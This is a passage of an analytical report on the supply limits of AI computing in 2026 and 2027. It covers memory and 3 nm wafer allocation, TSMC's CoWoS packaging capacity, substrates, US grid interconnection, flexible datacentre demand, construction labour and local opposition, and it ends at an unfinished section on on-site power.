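Patel correctly expected volumes of cheap and mid-range phones to fall most, and he said Xiaomi and Oppo were cutting theirs by half. In the third quarter, Apple's shipments held steady and Samsung's fell by 5%, while Xiaomi's fell by 29% and Oppo's by 39%, according to research firm Omdia's figures in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*.

Because of this pattern, the slump is freeing some memory but few of the logic wafers that AI needs most. Cheap phones contain less memory than expensive ones, and most do not use 3 nm chips. TSMC's revenue from phone chips still rose by 10% between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because chip orders rise before new iPhones go on sale.

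A fall in consumer device shipments may not free much more memory than suppliers had planned for. Chiam and colleagues thought memory makers had already allowed for a fall of 10–15%. If shipments of all consumer devices fell by the 16.7% that IDC forecasts for phones, the freed wafers would supply about 13–18% of a year's HBM demand, including the part suppliers had already planned for.

PCs face the same rise in memory costs, and Patel expected expensive PCs to hold up better too. In October, Wei said that high component prices were still hurting consumer markets and that TSMC was therefore planning cautiously for 2027.

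### Why early buyers got more

TSMC has not allocated its wafers by price. TechNode reported that 3 nm prices might rise by 15% in the second half of 2026, far less than the nearly fourfold rise in memory prices. Wei said a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase would drive TSMC's customers out of business, though he joked that he was jealous of a memory maker's 86% gross margin. When a supplier charges less than buyers would pay, the buyers compete in other ways, chiefly by ordering early and making firm commitments.

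According to Patel, Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did, and may have paid deposits too. It also checked that its suppliers of circuit boards and memory could keep up, so TSMC had less reason to fear that finished chips would sit in a warehouse. Google and Amazon had delays with some of their own chips, which made their forecasts less convincing.

Google asked TSMC for much more capacity in late 2025, partly because it had agreed to supply Anthropic with about a million TPUs. Patel thinks Google made that deal before it understood how much computing it would need itself. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Google then had to fill some of its datacentres with Nvidia's GPUs, although its own chips suit it better. Patel inferred these events from supply-chain data and says he is not certain of them.

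Patel says TSMC is also keener to supply wafers for Amazon's ordinary server processors than for Amazon's AI chips, because TSMC expects demand for the processors to be more stable. The interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would have more than 70% of 3 nm capacity in 2027, leaving only about 16% for all other AI chips. Nvidia's advantage may be shrinking, however. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Amazon's chip division was getting more 3 nm wafers, although Nvidia and Apple still had the most.

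Firm commitments can also increase supply, because they reduce how much a supplier would lose if demand collapsed. Suppose a new production line would earn $4 billion if demand holds and lose $6 billion if it collapses. The supplier breaks even on average if demand has a 60% chance of holding. If customers pay $4 billion in nonrefundable deposits, the possible loss falls to $2 billion and the break-even chance falls to 33%. A supplier that puts the chance at 50% would therefore build only with the deposits.

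Memory makers have increasingly relied on such commitments. According to Patel, Nvidia had about $90 billion of long-term contracts in March 2026 and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. By October, such agreements covered more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for the next two years. These deals pay for new fabs, but they may worsen the shortage for phone makers, because buyers without contracts have to compete for the remaining capacity. Patel says makers of cheaper phones have generally not signed long-term memory contracts.

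### Supply in 2027 and 2028

TSMC expects its annual 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. In April it forecast growth of 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, Focus Taiwan (2026) reports. If both forecasts are right, capacity will grow by at most about 45% in 2028, because two years of 70% growth would multiply it by 2.9 and it would already have more than doubled in 2027.

HBM can grow faster than DRAM as a whole by taking a larger share of the wafers. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM made up just under 9% of DRAM bits in 2026 but used about a quarter of the wafers. Suppose the industry makes 100 units of DRAM wafers in 2026, 25 of them for HBM, and expands by 20% a year, roughly the growth Micron expects in bit output. If HBM took all the new wafers, it would get 45 units in 2027, 80% more than in 2026, and 69 units in 2028, 53% more than in 2027. If each HBM bit also needed four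 times the wafer area of an ordinary DRAM bit in 2027, instead of three times, HBM bits would rise by only 35% that year.

| Supply | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers | about 25% | no figure; two more fabs due to open |
| TSMC's 2 nm wafers | more than 100% | at most about 45% |
| All DRAM, in bits | a little over 20% | a little over 20% |
| HBM, if it took all the new DRAM wafers | 35–80% | up to about 50% |

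HBM is unlikely to reach the top of these ranges, because AI servers also need more ordinary DRAM, which now earns memory makers good profits. AI's 3 nm wafers would allow 37 gigawatts of Rubin in 2027. That much Rubin would need about 6.3 million DRAM wafers, almost as many as all of SK Hynix's fabs will make in a year once M15X is at full production. Memory is therefore more likely than logic to limit AI chip production in 2027.

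## Advanced packaging: a shortage that new capacity reduced

Advanced packaging was the scarcest step in making AI chips until memory became the main shortage. TSMC does most of this work with its CoWoS process and has nearly doubled its capacity each year for three years. Packaging was still scarce in late 2026, but it probably limited AI chip output less than memory did.

### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. TSMC first makes the interposer, a silicon wafer that has wiring but no transistors. Copper-filled holes run down into it to carry power and signals. A machine then places tested logic chips and HBM stacks side by side on the wafer, and tiny solder bumps connect them to the wiring. Resin fills the gaps and holds the chips in place.

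Next, TSMC grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows, and adds larger solder bumps there. It cuts the wafer into units, each with its own logic chips and memory, and solders each unit to a substrate, a small circuit board with many layers of plastic and copper. The substrate spreads the dense connections out far enough to fit the server's main board. The finished package is then tested.

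In a newer version called CoWoS-L, resin replaces most of the silicon in the interposer. Small silicon bridges remain where neighbouring chips exchange data. TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to stay the mainstream package for AI chips through 2028, according to I-Connect007.

The wires on an interposer are many times wider than the finest lines on a 3 nm chip, so older lithography machines can print them, and a speck of dust that would ruin a transistor often does no harm. Packaging also takes far fewer steps than chipmaking. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) reports that CoWoS costs less to expand because it needs no EUV machines. In 2026, TSMC is devoting 10–20% of its capital spending, or $6–13 billion, to packaging, testing and mask-making combined, far less than to its advanced nodes.

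TSMC measures package size in reticles, where one reticle is the area of a single lithography exposure. The largest packages in volume production cover about 5.5 reticles, and about ten fit on a wafer. A gigawatt of Rubin is roughly 350,000 GPUs, so at ten per wafer it needs about 35,000 CoWoS wafers. At the $10,000 per wafer that TrendForce reports, these cost about $350 million, less than 1% of Patel's $50 billion for the whole gigawatt. AI companies can therefore easily afford more packaging.

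### How fast capacity has grown

CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, has been in short supply since 2023, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026). Epoch AI identifies it as the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Their share later fell to 80–85% as capacity grew, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tighter limit.

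These shares are only indirect evidence of a shortage, because four companies can use almost all of a product without being short of it. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called packaging a bottleneck in early 2025, even though capacity had quadrupled in less than two years. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* quotes him and gives TrendForce's projections of TSMC's capacity in 2025 and 2026.

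*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports industry talk that TSMC's CoWoS output will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports a plan for 260,000 a month by 2028. TSMC itself has forecast that capacity will grow by an average of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would multiply it by about 19. At that rate, reaching 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 implies a capacity of roughly 10,000 a month in 2022.

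| Date | TSMC's CoWoS wafers a month | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 (calculated) | no figure |
| 2025 | about 75,000 | over 90% a year |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–130,000 | 60–73% |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | at least 54–67% |
| 2028 | 260,000 | at most 30% |

Forecasters did not expect capacity to grow this fast. The Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES projected that TSMC would have capacity for only 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and that a shortage that year was unlikely. It expected the whole world to package about 1.3 million wafers in 2026. By April 2026, investors expected TSMC alone to package that many, and 2 million in 2027. Packaging stayed scarce despite the extra capacity, so DIGITIMES had underestimated demand even more than supply.

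### How large the shortage still is

In June 2026, institutional investors put the gap between supply and demand for TSMC's CoWoS packaging at about 20% and expected it to shrink to about 10% by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). With a 20% gap, there is capacity for 80 of every 100 wafers that customers want.

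TSMC's own statements differ on how severe the shortage is. In July, Wei told analysts that packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". Less than four weeks later, Jun He, who runs TSMC's packaging business, said the company had not fully met demand but was "getting very close". TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that he named memory and substrates as the bottlenecks instead. Both statements can be true, because even a 10% gap would leave some customers without the chips they planned to sell.

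News from the autumn fits Wei's account better. Chen found CoWoS still in short supply in September. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited supply-chain sources who said TSMC might raise prices by up to 20%, though TSMC had not confirmed this. A supplier that expected to catch up with demand soon would have less reason to raise prices that much. The gap has probably narrowed since 2025, but a reduction to 10% by the end of 2026 looks optimistic.

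If the gap does fall to 10%, TSMC will be able to package 90 wafers for every 100 that customers want. Capacity growth of 54–67% in 2027 would raise that 90 to between 139 and 150, so the shortage would end only if demand grew by less than about 40–50%. Every package also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the supply of HBM may determine whether packaging remains short. That supply could grow by anything from 35% to 80% in 2027. Growth of 35% would leave some packaging lines idle, while growth of 80% would make packaging short again.

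A comparison in gigawatts also suggests that packaging will not be the tightest input in 2027. Two million CoWoS wafers would support about 57 gigawatts of Rubin, while the 3 nm wafers allocated to AI would support about 37. The real margin is smaller, because Google's and Amazon's chips draw less power per package and so need more CoWoS wafers per gigawatt. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that the limit moved from packaging to HBM in the first half of 2026.

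### Why packaging could expand so quickly

TSMC can add packaging capacity within about a year of deciding to. Chen reported in July 2026 that packaging tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive, and that TSMC had not yet finished dividing its orders among the toolmakers. Tools ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027, in time to add to that year's output. A large chip fab whose construction began that month would probably produce its first wafers in 2029.

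Buildings for packaging are also easier to find. In 2024, TSMC bought a display factory in southern Taiwan from the panel maker Innolux to convert it for packaging. TSMC now has ten packaging plants.

He said that TSMC has also cut the development time for each new generation of CoWoS from about two years to one. Six quarters before production starts, TSMC publishes the conditions a package must meet, so suppliers and server makers take part earlier.

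Outside packaging firms have also added capacity. TrendForce reports an estimate of 50,000–60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at TSMC's packaging partners in 2026, on top of TSMC's own 120,000–140,000. ASE is the largest of these firms. Its subsidiary SPIL was building small quantities of packages similar to CoWoS before 2017, according to *日月光投控成長加速中 旗下矽品CoWoS、CPO背後共同貴人：輝達！* (李, 2026). SPIL earned NT$20.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

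That experience let SPIL take on AI work quickly, but the spare capacity is gone. In June, ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, said that AI customers had used up several years' worth of prepared capacity almost at once (DIGITIMES, *日月光吳田玉：AI一口氣塞爆產能 鬆口封測漲價有3層考量*, 2026). 三立新聞網's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成* reports that by late October the leading packaging firms were full and their excess orders were going to smaller firms. Further growth therefore has to come from new packaging lines.

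Small customers need the outside firms most. Chen and Chen report in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* that Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027.

### Intel's EMIB

Some designers are turning to EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS. Intel sets small silicon bridges into the substrate, under the edges of neighbouring chips, so the package needs no interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which help deliver power to the chips and memory above. TrendForce says Intel also benefits from having its packaging plants in the United States. TSMC does not plan to open its packaging plant in Arizona until 2029.

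Intel says EMIB-T already allows packages larger than 6 reticles and will allow more than 12 by 2028. According to 张, Wei said in October that he believed TSMC was the only company making 5-reticle packages in volume. Both could be right, since a technology can allow a certain size before any customer buys it in volume. EMIB-T will ease the shortage only when Intel can make large packages with few defects, because a failed package can ruin all the logic chips and HBM in it, which cost far more than the packaging. TSMC's yields on 5.5-reticle packages are already 98–99%.

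TSMC wants Intel to succeed at packaging, even though the two companies compete. Most of TSMC's revenue comes from wafers, and it can sell more of them if another company packages some of the chips. Wei told analysts in July that he welcomed Intel's technology for this reason. Packaging brought in only about 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so losing some of that business would reduce its revenue only slightly.

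### Larger packages and scarce materials

Designers keep putting more chips in each package because data moves faster within a package than between packages. TSMC is developing packages the size of 9 and 14 reticles. The larger one is due in 2028 and will hold about ten large logic chips and 20 HBM stacks.

Large rectangles fit badly on a round wafer. The table shows roughly how many packages fit in a simple grid, ignoring the gaps needed for cutting.

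| Package size | Packages per wafer | Total area packaged, in reticles |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 reticles | 10 | 55 |
| 9 reticles | 5 | 45 |
| 14 reticles | 2–3 | 28–42 |

Enlarging packages from 5.5 to 14 reticles would cut the silicon each wafer can carry by a quarter to a half. If TSMC doubled its wafer output by 2028 but made only the largest packages, the amount of silicon it packages would grow by between zero and about 50%. The average loss per wafer will be smaller in practice, because many customers will still use smaller packages.

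TSMC plans to replace the round wafer with a rectangular panel that wastes less space at the edges, a technology it calls CoPoS. Pilot production should begin in mid-2027. TrendForce expects full production in 2028 or 2029, with Nvidia's future Feynman chips as the first product. The largest packages could therefore arrive before the panels that make them economical.

Every package also needs a substrate, and larger packages need larger ones, often with more layers. ABF, an insulating film, separates the layers, and glass cloth stiffens the core. The best packages use T-glass, a cloth that expands very little when heated, which keeps the substrate from bending and breaking the solder joints. TrendForce reported in April that the CoWoS shortage had spread to substrates and packaging materials. Nvidia had secured T-glass early, while delays in getting critical components held back products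 at companies such as Google.

He expects ABF substrates to stay in short supply for the next few years. Buyers are spreading their orders over several suppliers, but each supplier's substrates bend and expand slightly differently, which makes the packaging process harder to control. EMIB also needs a substrate, and a more complicated one. If substrates run short, Intel and TSMC will compete for the same materials, and new packaging lines at either company will add little output.

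Testing may also hold up finished packages. Wei said in July that some customers' chips needed more testing equipment than expected and that the equipment was scarce. TSMC can move money between packaging and testing when either falls behind, but it still has to wait for the machines.

### What other inputs have in common with packaging

Packaging capacity grew quickly because TSMC could buy the tools in less than a year, put them in ordinary industrial buildings and share the work with other firms. Other inputs with these three features can probably grow quickly too, once their suppliers believe in the demand. Chip testing has most of these features. Advanced logic and DRAM lack the first two, and EUV machines lack all three, so paying more for these inputs does less to speed up their growth.

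Another major reason for the high growth rate is that packaging capacity started small. TSMC is adding capacity for about 45,000–55,000 CoWoS wafers a month during 2026, an increase of at least 60%. It is adding about as much capacity at 3 nm, but that is an increase of only 40–50% because its 3 nm capacity was already larger. Packaging will lose this advantage as its capacity grows.

Packaging capacity rose about sevenfold between 2022 and 2025, but the shortage continued because demand for AI chips rose just as fast. Short lead times also make it easier to correct a low forecast. The plan for 260,000 wafers a month in 2028 implies much slower growth that year, but TSMC can still order more tools in 2027 if customers need them.

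## Grid power and datacentre sites: connections, equipment, workers and local consent

In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast that his company had AI chips in stock that it could not plug in. It was short of what he called "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power connected. The remark became well-known evidence for the view that electricity, not chips, limits AI computing.

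A grid connection can take several years, while Amazon has finished datacentre buildings in as little as eight months. But US grids have a lot of capacity that is used only in the busiest hours of the year. How much AI computing they can support by 2030 depends largely on whether datacentres are allowed to use that capacity the rest of the time in exchange for cutting their demand when power is short.

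### How a datacentre gets connected

A developer first applies to the local utility, specifying the site, how much power it needs and when. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator then simulate the grid with the new datacentre running at full power during the busiest hours of the year. They repeat the simulation with important lines or power plants out of service. If a line would overload or the voltage would fall too far, the utility has to upgrade the network before connecting the datacentre, for example with thicker wires, new transformers or a new line.

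The developer and the utility agree on who pays, and the utility builds the upgrades and a substation for the site. Transformers in the substation reduce the high voltage of the transmission lines to a level the datacentre can use. Circuit breakers, the main part of the switchgear, cut the current when there is a fault. The utility then tests the equipment and switches on the power, often in stages.

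The upgrades usually take longest. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), reports that the slowest and most expensive are often those that let the grid deliver power in its most stressed hours. A datacentre that wants full power at all times, known as firm service, needs every upgrade. Under PJM's rules in late 2025, it would probably have had to wait until the last one was finished, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. A developer can therefore wait years for a line that the datacentre will need on only a few hot afternoons a year.

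### Waiting times

The studies alone take about two years in PJM, and the grid operator wants to cut this to one (PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026)). SPP, which runs the grid in several central states, has a process meant to answer large users within 90 days (Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026)). The times in the table cover different parts of the wait, so they are not directly comparable.

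| Grid | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | study of a request, 2026 | two years, or one under the new plan |
| SPP | study of a request, 2026 | 90 days |
| ERCOT (most of Texas) | target for a fast route opened in 2022 | two years or less |
| Slowest US utilities | whole wait, 2024 | 7–10 years |
| Dublin, Ireland | pause in new connections from 2022 | about six years |

Because a fast study does not shorten the construction that follows, SPP also lets large users connect before the upgrades are finished if it can interrupt their supply. They can stay on these terms for up to seven years, which suggests SPP thinks upgrades might take that long.

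Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, said in early 2022 that it did not expect to connect more datacentres around Dublin before 2028. In December 2025 the Irish regulator made it possible for new datacentres to connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand.

Speculative requests make the queues longer. A developer that wants one site may apply for several and build on the one that gets power first. If it asks four utilities for a gigawatt each, engineers have to study four gigawatts of demand, though only one will be built. To discourage such requests, PJM wants applicants to put up more money and show earlier that they are ready to build.

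### Transformers and switchgear

Utilities and datacentre owners also have to wait for electrical equipment. Norris and colleagues collected figures from 2023 and 2024, when the shortage was already severe.

| Equipment | Lead time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, mid-2024 | 2–5 years | less than a year in 2020; costs up 80% |
| High-voltage circuit breakers, late 2023 | 151 weeks | about 66 weeks a year earlier |
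| Circuit breakers bought by a federal power agency, 2024 | up to 4.5 years for lower voltages, 5.5 for higher | prices up 140% in two years |

Transformer manufacturers cannot expand production quickly, because they build each large transformer to order and workers wind much of it by hand. But a company that expects to build many datacentres can order transformers before it has chosen the sites, because transformers are a small part of the total cost. Smaller developers and utilities, which often order only once a project is certain, face the full wait.

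### How much electricity datacentres use

Official estimates usually give energy use in terawatt-hours per year. A constant one-gigawatt load uses 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that US datacentres had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It forecast 325 to 580 terawatt-hours for 2028, a wide range because nobody knew how many AI chips companies would buy or how heavily they would use them. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that datacentres worldwide had used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and would use about 945 in 2030.

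Both forecasts now look low. In March 2026, Patel expected builders to add about 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States during the year, or about 25 gigawatts including cooling and losses. If these datacentres draw 80% of the 25 gigawatts on average, they will use 175 terawatt-hours a year, as much as all US datacentres used in 2023. Three years of building at this rate would match the growth that the agency forecast for the whole world between 2024 and 2030.

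The 20 gigawatts are roughly twice what builders added in 2025, judging by how fast computing power and efficiency have grown. Patel said OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts in March 2026 and would end the year with 5 or 6. Meta was adding as much capacity in 2026 as it had in all its datacentres in 2022.

Grid planners forecast peak demand instead of yearly energy because they have to build for the busiest hour. PJM forecast in 2025 that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with datacentres responsible for 30 of them, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from FERC, the federal agency that regulates electricity transmission between states. Norris and colleagues cite a national forecast of up to 65 gigawatts of new datacentre demand by 2029.

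These forecasts can change a lot in a year. ComEd, the utility for Chicago, told PJM that it expected 11 gigawatts of extra large-user demand by 2040, more than double the 5 gigawatts it had expected a year before. Then, in autumn 2026, utilities across PJM lowered their forecasts. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of emergency generating capacity and might now need as little as 630, according to analysts quoted in the trade article *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Forecasts differ mainly because utilities have to guess which requests are real, when each datacentre will open and how much of its requested power it will use.

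### Spare capacity outside peak hours

Electricity demand peaks on a few very hot or cold days, and grid owners build enough power plants and lines to meet those peaks. Much of this equipment is idle for the rest of the year. A datacentre can use the spare capacity if it cuts its grid use during peak hours by switching to its own generators, moving work to another site or running fewer chips.

Norris and colleagues calculated how much new demand US grids could accept on these terms. They studied 22 grid areas that together serve 95% of the country's peak demand. For each one, they took the seasonal peaks that planners already prepare for as a limit. They then added a constant new load to every hour of past demand and worked out how much of it the grid operator would have to cut to stay under the limit:

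share cut = energy cut over the year / (new load × 8,760 hours)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grid can serve 100 gigawatts and new datacentres add a constant 10 gigawatts of demand. Existing demand exceeds 90 gigawatts in 50 hours of the year, by 4 gigawatts on average. The datacentres have to give up 50 × 4 = 200 gigawatt-hours of the 87,600 they would otherwise use in a year, or 0.23%. The researchers increased the new load until this share reached 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%.

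| Share cut | All 22 areas | PJM | ERCOT | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13 GW | 7 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 18 GW | 10 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 24 GW | 15 GW | 2.5 hours |

A cut of 0.25% equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Most cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over more hours. In nearly 90% of those hours, the new datacentres could keep at least half their power.

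Cutting its power demand would cost a datacentre little. A gigawatt of AI capacity rents for $10–13 billion a year, according to figures in Patel's interview, so losing 0.25% of the year would cost about $25–33 million, whereas waiting another year for firm service would cost a full year's rent.

Patel makes a similar argument, but his depends on new equipment. He says that adding enough batteries and rarely used power plants to cover the peaks would free 20% of the US grid for datacentres. He takes the grid to be roughly one terawatt, so 20% is 200 gigawatts. Norris and colleagues' figures imply a peak demand of about 760 gigawatts, which would make it about 150 gigawatts.

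### Objections to relying on flexible demand

The Duke study looks at total supply in each grid area and ignores the limits of individual lines. A grid can have ten spare gigawatts and still be unable to deliver one of them to a particular town. This matters most where datacentres cluster, as in northern Virginia. Groups that promote better use of power lines told FERC that the concentration there was creating intense pressure for new lines. The study also ignores how long power plants take to start and how quickly they can change their output. It says flexible demand can speed up connections but cannot replace all new power plants and lines.

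In PJM, flexibility would cover only part of the expected growth. PJM could accept 18 gigawatts at a 0.5% cut and 24 at a 1% cut, but it forecast that datacentres would add 30 by 2030. The true figures for what it could accept are probably lower, because PJM has already missed its reserve capacity target (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

Owners of power plants and lines traditionally do their maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low. Datacentres draw nearly the same power all year, which makes it harder to keep the grid reliable in those seasons, as PJM's Christopher Pilong told a FERC conference in October (PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026)). If a tenth of the power plants are down for maintenance in April, the grid has less spare capacity that month than the low demand alone suggests.

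Grid operators have had trouble with datacentres that disconnect without warning. Supply and demand have to match at every moment, so a sudden fall in demand disturbs voltage and frequency, as losing a power plant does. On July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 gigawatts of datacentres in the PJM region switched to their own generators after a routine fault on a power line. It was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history, according to *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026). PJM kept the grid stable and has asked FERC to approve rules that would keep datacentres connected through such faults.

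The July event also supports the case for flexibility. Several gigawatts of datacentres left the grid almost at once and kept running. If they did this at an agreed time and speed, it would help the operator instead of surprising it.

### Rules for flexible datacentres

A datacentre can use spare capacity only if the rules let it connect on those terms. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider common rules for large users. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the regional grid operators either to justify their existing rules or to propose new ones. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large user as a new customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site, connected above 69 kilovolts. It also told PJM to consider services for users that are willing and able to limit their demand. According to the law firm White & Case, the orders do not apply to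 regions without such an operator, and FERC has left its rulemaking open for those regions.

SPP has gone furthest, with its 90-day studies and interruptible service. PJM has had more trouble. According to *Strike Two* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026), PJM wanted to let new datacentres connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan in October. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on states' powers and appeared to discriminate against some users.

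PJM's independent market monitor wanted PJM to be stricter, and asked FERC in November 2025 to let it keep large users waiting until there was enough generation and transmission for them. FERC denied the complaint, according to RTO Insider.

On November 16, the grid operator PJM filed a new plan to study datacentres and power plants together in a one-year process. The plan includes new services for users that can limit their demand. FERC wants these to include an interim service that lets a datacentre start while the utility builds the upgrades. PJM has asked for a decision by mid-March 2027. Other operators filed plans on the same day, many of them about flexible demand and datacentres that bring their own supply (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

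John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues that PJM's plan would delay both new power plants and new customers (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). A combined study does carry that risk, because complicated requests could hold up simple ones in the same batch. Until FERC decides, PJM has flexible services only for datacentres that share a connection with a power plant.

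Texas makes most of its own grid rules, because its grid has few links to other states and FERC has little authority over it. ERCOT, the Texas operator, has offered flexible users a faster route to connection since 2022. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after 2025 to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. Texas is therefore ahead of PJM in making flexibility a normal condition of connection.

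### Building the datacentre

Constructing the building is rarely the slowest part of a datacentre project. A datacentre needs none of a chip factory's special air or vibration control, and a developer can sometimes use an existing building. Musk's AI company started its Memphis site in an idle appliance factory. But builders still have to install the wiring and cooling, which takes many skilled workers.

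The company Crusoe is building a 1.2-gigawatt site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. The site had about 5,000 workers at its peak, according to Patel's interviewer, or a little over 4,000 per gigawatt. At that rate, building 20 gigawatts at once would take about 83,000 workers. If chipmakers make 115–155 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030 and 70% of them go to the United States, as they do now, builders there would need 335,000 to 450,000 workers at once.

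The interviewer put the number of US electricians at about 800,000, and most of them already have other work. An apprentice usually needs four or five years to qualify, so people who begin in 2027 will help only after 2030. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" but does not think it will be the main one. He expects electricians' wages to double or triple, which would attract workers from other kinds of construction and from Europe. Datacentre owners can afford the higher wages, because labour costs little compared with the chips.

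Patel expects factory assembly to save more labour than recruitment can add. Today, crews connect thousands of separate pieces on site. A factory can instead assemble and test a whole block of power equipment, such as one supplying two megawatts, before shipping it. About 500 blocks of that size would serve a gigawatt. Factories can do the same with cooling equipment, which would relieve the shortage of plumbers, and with entire rows of servers.

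Denser racks also help, because they leave far fewer cables to connect. An Nvidia rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts today and will draw almost a megawatt in the coming Kyber generation, so a gigawatt will need little more than 1,000 racks instead of nearly 8,000. The first companies to use new modules will probably have delays while they learn, but those that keep the old methods will run short of workers. If modules halve the work on site, the 2030 figure falls to between 170,000 and 225,000 people, still at least twice as many as in 2026.

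### Local opposition

Developers also need the consent of local residents, which became harder to get in 2026. On November 3, US voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict datacentre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

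The complaint about bills has some basis. PJM says that a shortfall of new power plants is driving up prices and that large users such as datacentres are the only major source of growing demand. Under its November plan, PJM would show states how much of the cost of new lines comes from datacentres, so that the states can charge the owners. If other customers stop paying for these upgrades, one reason for opposing datacentres will weaken.

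Patel argued in March that the United States has plenty of land and that developers can go to places with few restrictions, such as rural parts of Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico. Forty-one measures cover only a tiny part of the country, which is consistent with his argument. But a grid connection belongs to a particular site, so local opposition adds the most delay to projects that depend on the grid. A developer who loses a vote after three years of studies and upgrades cannot move the connection to the next county, and may have to join another queue.

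### Was power the main limit?

Nadella's remark shows that Microsoft had more chips than places to put them in late 2025. The problem persisted a year later, when Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. In March, Patel reported datacentre delays at Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Amazon and Google. The late sites may have lacked grid power, transformers, workers or finished buildings, so these delays do not prove that electricity itself was short.

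In 2026, power constraints delayed particular companies and places, but the shortage of chips probably limited the total growth of AI computing. Memory prices rose almost fourfold in a year, and customers made large deposits to secure future supply. If power had been the main limit across the industry, unused chips would have piled up and buyers would have ordered fewer. TSMC's inspectors also found that the cloud companies were well prepared with sites and power.

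This may not last if AI computing keeps growing at its current pace. Builders would want to add about 38 gigawatts in the United States in 2027 and 72 in 2028. Norris and colleagues found 76 to 126 gigawatts of room on the grid, which could support about 60 to 100 gigawatts of AI capacity after cooling and losses. Datacentres built in 2025 and 2026 have already taken as much as 30 gigawatts of that capacity. Without new power plants, even fully flexible datacentres would fill the rest in 2027 or 2028. Many of the power lines that utilities start planning now will not be ready until after 2030, so developers who want to grow faster than the grid will have to generate their own electricity.

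## On-site power: turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries

Patel forecast in March 2026 that, by the end of the decade, about half of new AI capacity would run on electricity generated at the datacentre. On-site generation almost always costs more than grid power, but a grid connection can take years, and a developer with its own generators can start much sooner.

The largest gas turbines are mostly sold out for years ahead, but many other machines can generate power. AI companies can afford expensive or inefficient ones because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing.

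### xAI's turbines in Memphis

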